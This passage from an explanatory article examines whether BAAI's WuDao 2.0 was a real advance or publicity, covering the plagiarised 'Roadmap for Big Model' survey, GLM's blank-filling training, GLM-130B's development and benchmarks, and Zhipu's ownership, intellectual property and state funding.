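Wiggers drew on what Jack Clark, a former OpenAI policy director, called "model diffusion", the spread of GPT-3-style models to many companies and governments. Wiggers put WuDao alongside projects in Russia, France and South Korea. Clark thought countries would want their own models partly because a model reflects the culture in its training data. This interpretation has held up better than the talk of a Chinese lead, since it depends only on BAAI being able to build such models.

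Within days, some reporters pointed out that BAAI had explained little about how it trained the model, what was in the data or what anyone could do with it. Leahy told Tang that people in the West had found it "a bit difficult to get details". Smith told his listeners that the model was not directly comparable with GPT-3.

### Hua Zhibing, the virtual student

BAAI also showed the public Hua Zhibing, the virtual student in Tang's department, who appeared as an animated young woman and was easier to picture than a parameter count. AI Business reported that the developers had used WuDao to create her appearance, voice, background music and artwork. But Du credited Xiaoice with the voice support for such characters, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance came from WuDao.

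Tang predicted that a character starting at the level of a six-year-old would reach that of a twelve-year-old within a year. He didn't say how to measure this. He hoped the character would master skills first and make breakthroughs in reasoning and emotional interaction later, but according to Tsinghua's feature, it could already reason and react to emotions, as well as compose music, answer questions and write code. Tang's version is more believable. The character was good publicity for WuDao, but without published tests it added little evidence about the model's abilities.

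### Advance, demonstration or publicity?

Ding and Xiao, political scientists who studied 26 large Chinese models, called WuDao 2.0 "overhyped". They objected that reports had presented a family of models as a single system, that differences in prompting made some comparisons with GPT-3 unreliable, and that no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. Their table of the 26 models includes CogView, Wen Lan 2.0, Wen Yuan 2.0 and the BaGuaLu runs on Sunway, but not the 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

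There is a strong case that WuDao 2.0 was a publicity exercise. BAAI advertised the model's size next to benchmark results that smaller models had earned, and neither the launch nor Hua Zhibing gave outsiders a way to test it. The size record also soon became much less significant. Ding and Xiao note that the race for size slowed after the British lab DeepMind released Chinchilla, which showed that more training data could matter as much as more parameters.

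But the engineering had value beyond publicity. FastMoE let researchers without Google's hardware train mixture-of-experts models, and the Sunway runs showed that a Chinese machine could hold models of more than a trillion parameters. The 1.75-trillion-parameter model makes most sense as a systems demonstration of this kind, which BAAI then promoted as if it were a finished product.

The smaller models have the best claim to be a research advance. Training on text and images together is unstable with 16-bit numbers, which save memory but can't hold very large values. An ordinary model of CogView's size failed within 1,000 steps. Ding and colleagues fixed this by scaling values down before the two operations where they overflowed, and by adding a step at the end of each branch of a layer to keep its output within bounds. They published both techniques along with what they called the first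 large open-source text-to-image transformer. Although Ding and Xiao criticize the hype, they also list WuDao among BAAI's "breakthrough models", which is fair to the family as a whole but not to its largest model.

### The plagiarised survey

BAAI's next large publication damaged its reputation. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), posted on 26 March, surveyed 16 topics, from data and computing systems to protein research. It was about 200 pages long and had around 100 authors from universities, BAAI and companies including Huawei and Tencent. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 290*, read it as the kind of statement of intent a big private lab would make. He thought BAAI's ties to government and universities would spread any resulting models more evenly through China.

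Days later, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, showed in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* (2022) that the survey contained copied text. He wrote that one of his co-authors had recognised passages from their own paper on finding duplicated text. Carlini ran that paper's software on the survey and a large collection of conference papers. To exclude stock phrases, he looked for runs of at least ten words that appeared in the survey and in exactly one earlier paper. He found copying from at least a dozen other papers. One passage kept the original's "we show" but dropped the percent sign from "1%".

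Carlini later asked readers not to start a witch hunt. He said about 1% of published papers had a higher proportion of copied text, and that junior authors might have misunderstood the rules or been under pressure. Ding and Xiao report that journalists suspected senior researchers had handed sections to graduate students, sometimes giving them only a week to write.

BAAI apologised in mid-April. According to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), it asked the authors to review the text rigorously, and promised an independent investigation by outside experts and consequences for those responsible. Sha Yuan, the first-named author and Tang's former postdoctoral researcher, withdrew the paper on 20 April. Tang was connected to the project at least through her, but Carlini's comparison doesn't show who wrote or approved the copied passages. The case reflects badly on how BAAI managed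 a very large team, but it doesn't affect the WuDao benchmark results.

### The US Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, saying that the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Suppliers need a licence to send organisations on the list American goods or technology covered by export controls. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. BAAI was reportedly added that March, in a round of listings for which the department also cited military uses of AI and advanced computing. BAAI, too, called the decision baseless and said it should be withdrawn. Tang had worried in 2021 about a break with the United States, and the two listings brought it closer.

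## What passed from WuDao to GLM and Zhipu?

Zhipu was already more than a year old when WuDao began in autumn 2020. According to its prospectus, the company started developing GLM in 2020, released the ten-billion-parameter GLM-10B in September 2021, and followed it with GLM-130B in August 2022. Zhipu issued the prospectus under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, on 30 December 2025, before selling shares in Hong Kong.

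In the prospectus's list of milestones, Zhipu presents GLM as its own pretraining framework and doesn't mention WuDao. Tsinghua University, however, credits GLM to WuDao's Wen Hui branch. Both accounts can be true, since some of the same people worked for Tang's laboratory, BAAI and the company. Wen Hui had 11.3 billion parameters when BAAI presented it in March 2021, six months before the date Zhipu gives for GLM-10B. The two models were probably closely related, though the difference in size suggests that GLM-10B wasn't just Wen Hui renamed.

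### Zhipu's first owners

The founders registered Zhipu on 11 June 2019 with capital of 10 million yuan. The prospectus gives the first shareholdings:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| Beijing Lianpai, a partnership run by Liu Debing, now Zhipu's chairman | 49.38% |
| Tang Jie | 21.97% |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% |
| CAS Star, a venture capital fund | 10.67% |
| Li Juanzi, also a Tsinghua professor | 4.00% |
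| Liu and two other founders, held directly | 2.00% |

Liu owned about 93% of Lianpai, so Tang had the second-largest personal stake. The veteran Tsinghua researcher Zhang Bo was also a partner in Lianpai. The prospectus names him as Zhipu's chief scientist, a title that other accounts give to Tang.

This arrangement fits the rules that Tsinghua's technology-transfer office presented in October 2022. When the university puts technology into a start-up in return for shares, neither the university nor its teachers may be the controlling or largest shareholder. Teachers can't normally be executives, but with permission they may serve as directors, advisers or chief scientists. These rules may not have applied in 2019, but they show why a professor might leave the largest stake to someone else.

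By the time of the listing, new investors had reduced Tang's share to 6.66%, worth about HK$3.1 billion at the offer price. He belonged to a group of founders and partnerships that had agreed to act together. The group held about 33% of Zhipu and counted as its controlling shareholders. Liu was in charge of the partnerships that held most of the group's shares.

Huakong Technology Transfer has worked with Tsinghua. The university's case study of Infinigence AI, another company built on its research, lists Huakong alongside the university's research office as an agency that helped transfer the technology (Tsinghua University, 2026). Tsinghua first licensed patents to Infinigence and later exchanged them for shares. Zhipu may have had a similar arrangement, which would explain why a technology-transfer firm was among its first owners. But the prospectus classes Huakong as an independent third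 party, and the case study doesn't establish that the university owned Huakong or had any claim on its Zhipu shares.

Zhipu's early products used knowledge graphs, Tang's speciality before WuDao. The company says that its decision to start pretraining language models and the steady income from these products both helped raise its valuation in its first funding rounds.

### How GLM learns by filling blanks

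When Tang's group developed GLM, most language models learned in one of two ways. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, hides scattered words in a text and predicts each from the words on both sides. This works well for tasks such as classifying a sentence, but it doesn't teach the model to write. GPT models learn to write by predicting each word from the words before it, but they can't use later words to interpret earlier ones.

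GLM combines the two. Take the sentence "Tang teaches computer science at a university in Beijing." The training program hides a span, such as "computer science", and puts a marker in its place. The model reads the remaining words in both directions, so it can use "university" to interpret "teaches". It then generates the hidden words in order. To predict "computer" it uses the whole visible sentence, and to predict "science" it uses the visible sentence plus "computer". The probability of the full answer is:

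P(computer science | visible words) = P(computer | visible words) × P(science | visible words, computer).

If the model gives "computer" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "science" 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.18, which training is meant to raise.

GLM's training exercise resembles BERT's when the blank is one word long, and GPT's when the blank runs from the end of a prompt to the end of the text, except that GLM still reads the prompt in both directions. GLM-130B used one marker for short blanks and another for long passages, according to the laboratory's post introducing the model (Tsinghua KEG, 2022).

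In the GLM paper, Du Zhengxiao of Tang's laboratory and his co-authors found that the method outperformed BERT, GPT and Google's T5 when the models were the same size and trained on the same data. This is good evidence for the method at the sizes they tested, which were far below 130 billion parameters.

It is less clear how much of the method survives in Zhipu's recent models. In the prospectus, the company still bases its claim to technical leadership on the GLM framework and its mix of one-directional and two-directional reading. But this is a general description for investors, and it isn't evidence that Zhipu trained GLM-4.5, its main model of July 2025, by filling blanks. The name GLM shows that the series continued, but Zhipu could have kept the name while replacing the method. Like WuDao 2.0 and unlike GLM-130B, GLM-4.5 is a mixture of experts.

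### GLM-130B

The plan for GLM-130B came from a meeting at KEG in December 2021. The team wanted a dense model for Chinese and English that anyone could download. It contrasted this model with GPT-3, which most people couldn't obtain, and with its own 1.75-trillion-parameter mixture of experts. The team chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 260 gigabytes, and a server with eight of Nvidia's 40-gigabyte A100 chips has 320 gigabytes of memory.

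At first no organisation would pay for such a large project and let the team give the result away. In January 2022 the team made a first attempt on a small number of borrowed GPUs, but machines failed at random, memory ran out unexpectedly, and the parameter updates sometimes grew out of control. Tsinghua KEG admitted that it had "significantly underestimated" the difficulty, and that training a 100-billion-parameter model was different from training one with 10 billion. These problems suggest that WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, was not thoroughly trained, since a team that had thoroughly trained it would probably have met many of them already.

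Some of WuDao's engineers helped to solve them. PACMAN, a Tsinghua high-performance computing group, joined to find the faults. Its contributors included Jiaao He, the main programmer of FastMoE, and Zixuan Ma, the first author of *BaGuaLu*. In March the team was still short of computing power and made test runs on several kinds of hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips and the Sunway supercomputer. It also tried a technique from CogView to keep training stable, but eventually chose a newer one, DeepNorm.

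Zhipu agreed on 26 April to sponsor the computing. Training began on 6 May on 768 A100 chips across 96 servers. By 3 July the model had processed more than 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. For about 95% of the training, the model filled in blanks in text from the Pile for English and several collections for Chinese. The rest used 70 sets of worked tasks with instructions.

At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training GLM-130B took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly as many as training GPT-3. There is no evidence that WuDao 2.0, which had more than thirteen times as many parameters in total, had such a long training run.

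In the laboratory's tests, GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, 0.9 points above GPT-3. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it scored 80.2%, against 76.2% for GPT-3 and 77.9% for Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. It also beat Baidu's 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan by wide margins on 12 sets of Chinese tasks. The LAMBADA result is weaker evidence of general ability than it seems, because GLM is trained to fill in blanks, which is also what LAMBADA requires. The lead on MMLU is small, but the test is broad, and outsiders could check the result because the team released the model and code.

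Zhipu lists GLM-130B among its milestones as a model the company released. According to the laboratory's post, Zhipu sponsored the project, sent a team to help test the model and build its demonstration website, and employed six of the 31 people credited. The other 25 were from Tsinghua. The student leaders, Zeng Aohan and Liu Xiao, belonged to KEG, and Tang led the project under the names of KEG and BAAI. It is therefore fairer to call GLM-130B a Tsinghua model that Zhipu paid to train. It gave the company a finished model to build on, and Zhipu says the release helped raise its valuation in a later funding round.

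### Where WuDao's people went

Tang's 2023 lecture slides credit many of the same people for WuDao and GLM. The WuDao credits also include people who later built models elsewhere.

| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Du Zhengxiao | First author of the GLM paper | GLM-130B, then core research staff at Zhipu |
| Ding Ming | First author of the CogView paper | GLM-130B |
| Zeng Aohan | Co-author of the FastMoE paper | Joint leader of GLM-130B |
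| Yang Zhilin | Co-author on GLM, P-tuning and FastMoE | Founded Moonshot AI, developer of the Kimi chatbot |
| Liu Zhiyuan | Language models at Tsinghua | GLM-130B, and co-founded ModelBest, which makes small models |
| Lin Junyang | Co-author of the CogView paper | Language models at Alibaba |

Du's path from WuDao to Zhipu is the best documented, since the prospectus names him among the company's core research employees. Most of the others who worked on GLM-130B were still at Tsinghua in 2022, and working on a model that Zhipu sponsored didn't make them Zhipu employees.

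The line between Zhipu and academia remained unclear. One of the partnerships through which Zhipu rewards its staff includes 16 "consultants", all of them full-time interns. They write code and work on pretraining and algorithms, and most are probably graduate students, though not necessarily at Tsinghua. Zhipu also says that its researchers and academic advisers have together produced about 500 influential papers. The company is only six years old, so a large share of those papers must have come from university work.

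Zhipu gained another WuDao contributor by buying his company. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua associate professor whom Tang's slides also credit, founded Lingxin Intelligence in late 2021. TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023) reported that Zhipu invested in 2021 and again in 2023, then bought the whole company. An industry insider valued Lingxin at hundreds of millions of yuan, but according to the prospectus, Zhipu paid 73 million yuan in cash for the 95% it didn't already own, which values the whole company at about 77 million. The prospectus is the better source, since Zhipu had to account for the purchase in it.

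WuDao gave researchers from several institutions, including Yang, Liu Zhiyuan and Lin, early practice with large models. They took that experience to companies that now compete with one another, so Zhipu is not WuDao's only successor.

### The intellectual property

The most direct sign of a transfer of property is in Zhipu's first funding round, the "angel" round, completed in January 2022. Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan Technology received shares representing 526,316 yuan of registered capital. It paid with intellectual property that an appraisal had valued at about 20.37 million yuan as of 31 March 2021. Zhipu's registered capital had been 10 million yuan, so the new stake was:

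526,316 ÷ (10,000,000 + 526,316) = 5.0%.

Innovation Zhiyuan probably belongs to BAAI. Its name includes Zhiyuan, BAAI's Chinese name, and the valuation date is the end of the month when BAAI presented WuDao 1.0. BAAI was also discussing uses of its models with Zhipu that month. But other firms could use the name Zhiyuan, and the prospectus doesn't list Innovation Zhiyuan's owner.

The prospectus also doesn't identify the property. It could have been software, patents, data or trained models, and rights to Wen Hui's work are the obvious candidate, given Zhipu's later use of GLM. The 1.75-trillion-parameter model is much less likely, because BAAI announced it two months after the valuation date. Tang's group had published the idea behind GLM for anyone to use, so Zhipu didn't need to buy it. But a purchase could have given Zhipu clear rights to code or patents, which matter to a company that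 sells its technology and describes it as developed in-house.

Innovation Zhiyuan got good terms. Each yuan of registered capital cost it about 39 yuan in appraised property, while investors in the next round paid 66.5 yuan in cash. In February 2023 it transferred about a quarter of its original stake to two funds run by Qiming, a venture capital firm. In August 2025 it sold 165,242 shares for 80 million yuan, nearly four times the appraised value of everything it had put in. By the time of the prospectus, it held 0.23% of Zhipu, worth about HK$109 million at the offer price. If it did belong to BAAI, the institute earned a large return from a company that its academic head had helped to found. That makes the independence of the original appraisal important, but the prospectus doesn't name the appraiser.

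### Beijing's state funds

Public money from Beijing reached Zhipu directly in 2024. A city fund for the AI industry invested 200 million yuan in a round that closed in November. In December, a fund controlled by Haidian district invested 500 million and one controlled by Daxing district invested 300 million. The total of 1 billion yuan was about 12% of the money Zhipu raised from investors before its listing. Just before the listing, the three funds together owned about 5.3% of the company.

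The city and Haidian had also launched BAAI, so the same governments supported the institute first and Zhipu later. Some of BAAI's corporate backers also came to support Zhipu. Meituan invested 300 million yuan in 2023, and a fund linked to Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, invested 150 million in 2024.

This doesn't make Zhipu a continuation of WuDao under another name. The Beijing funds invested more than three years after WuDao 2.0, when Zhipu already had products and revenue, and other local governments were investing on a similar scale. A fund backed largely by a district of Tianjin contributed 950 million yuan in December 2024, nearly as much as the three Beijing funds combined. State-backed funds from Zhuhai and Shanghai each contributed 500 million yuan in 2025. Local governments were competing for a successful AI company, which explains these investments better than loyalty to a BAAI project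 does.

### WuDao after 2021

In 2022 KEG called the 1.75-trillion-parameter model "previous work". It planned to return to mixtures of experts by using FastMoE and a faster successor to expand GLM-130B, possibly to ten trillion parameters. It also wanted sponsors for further training of GLM-130B, which was dense, because it understood DeepMind's Chinchilla research to mean that a model of that size needed about ten times as much text.

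BAAI kept the WuDao name for its own models. In June 2023 it released WuDao 3.0, another family of systems, which included the Aquila language models. The Aquila models were dense and had only billions of parameters. BAAI developed them separately from Zhipu's GLM series.
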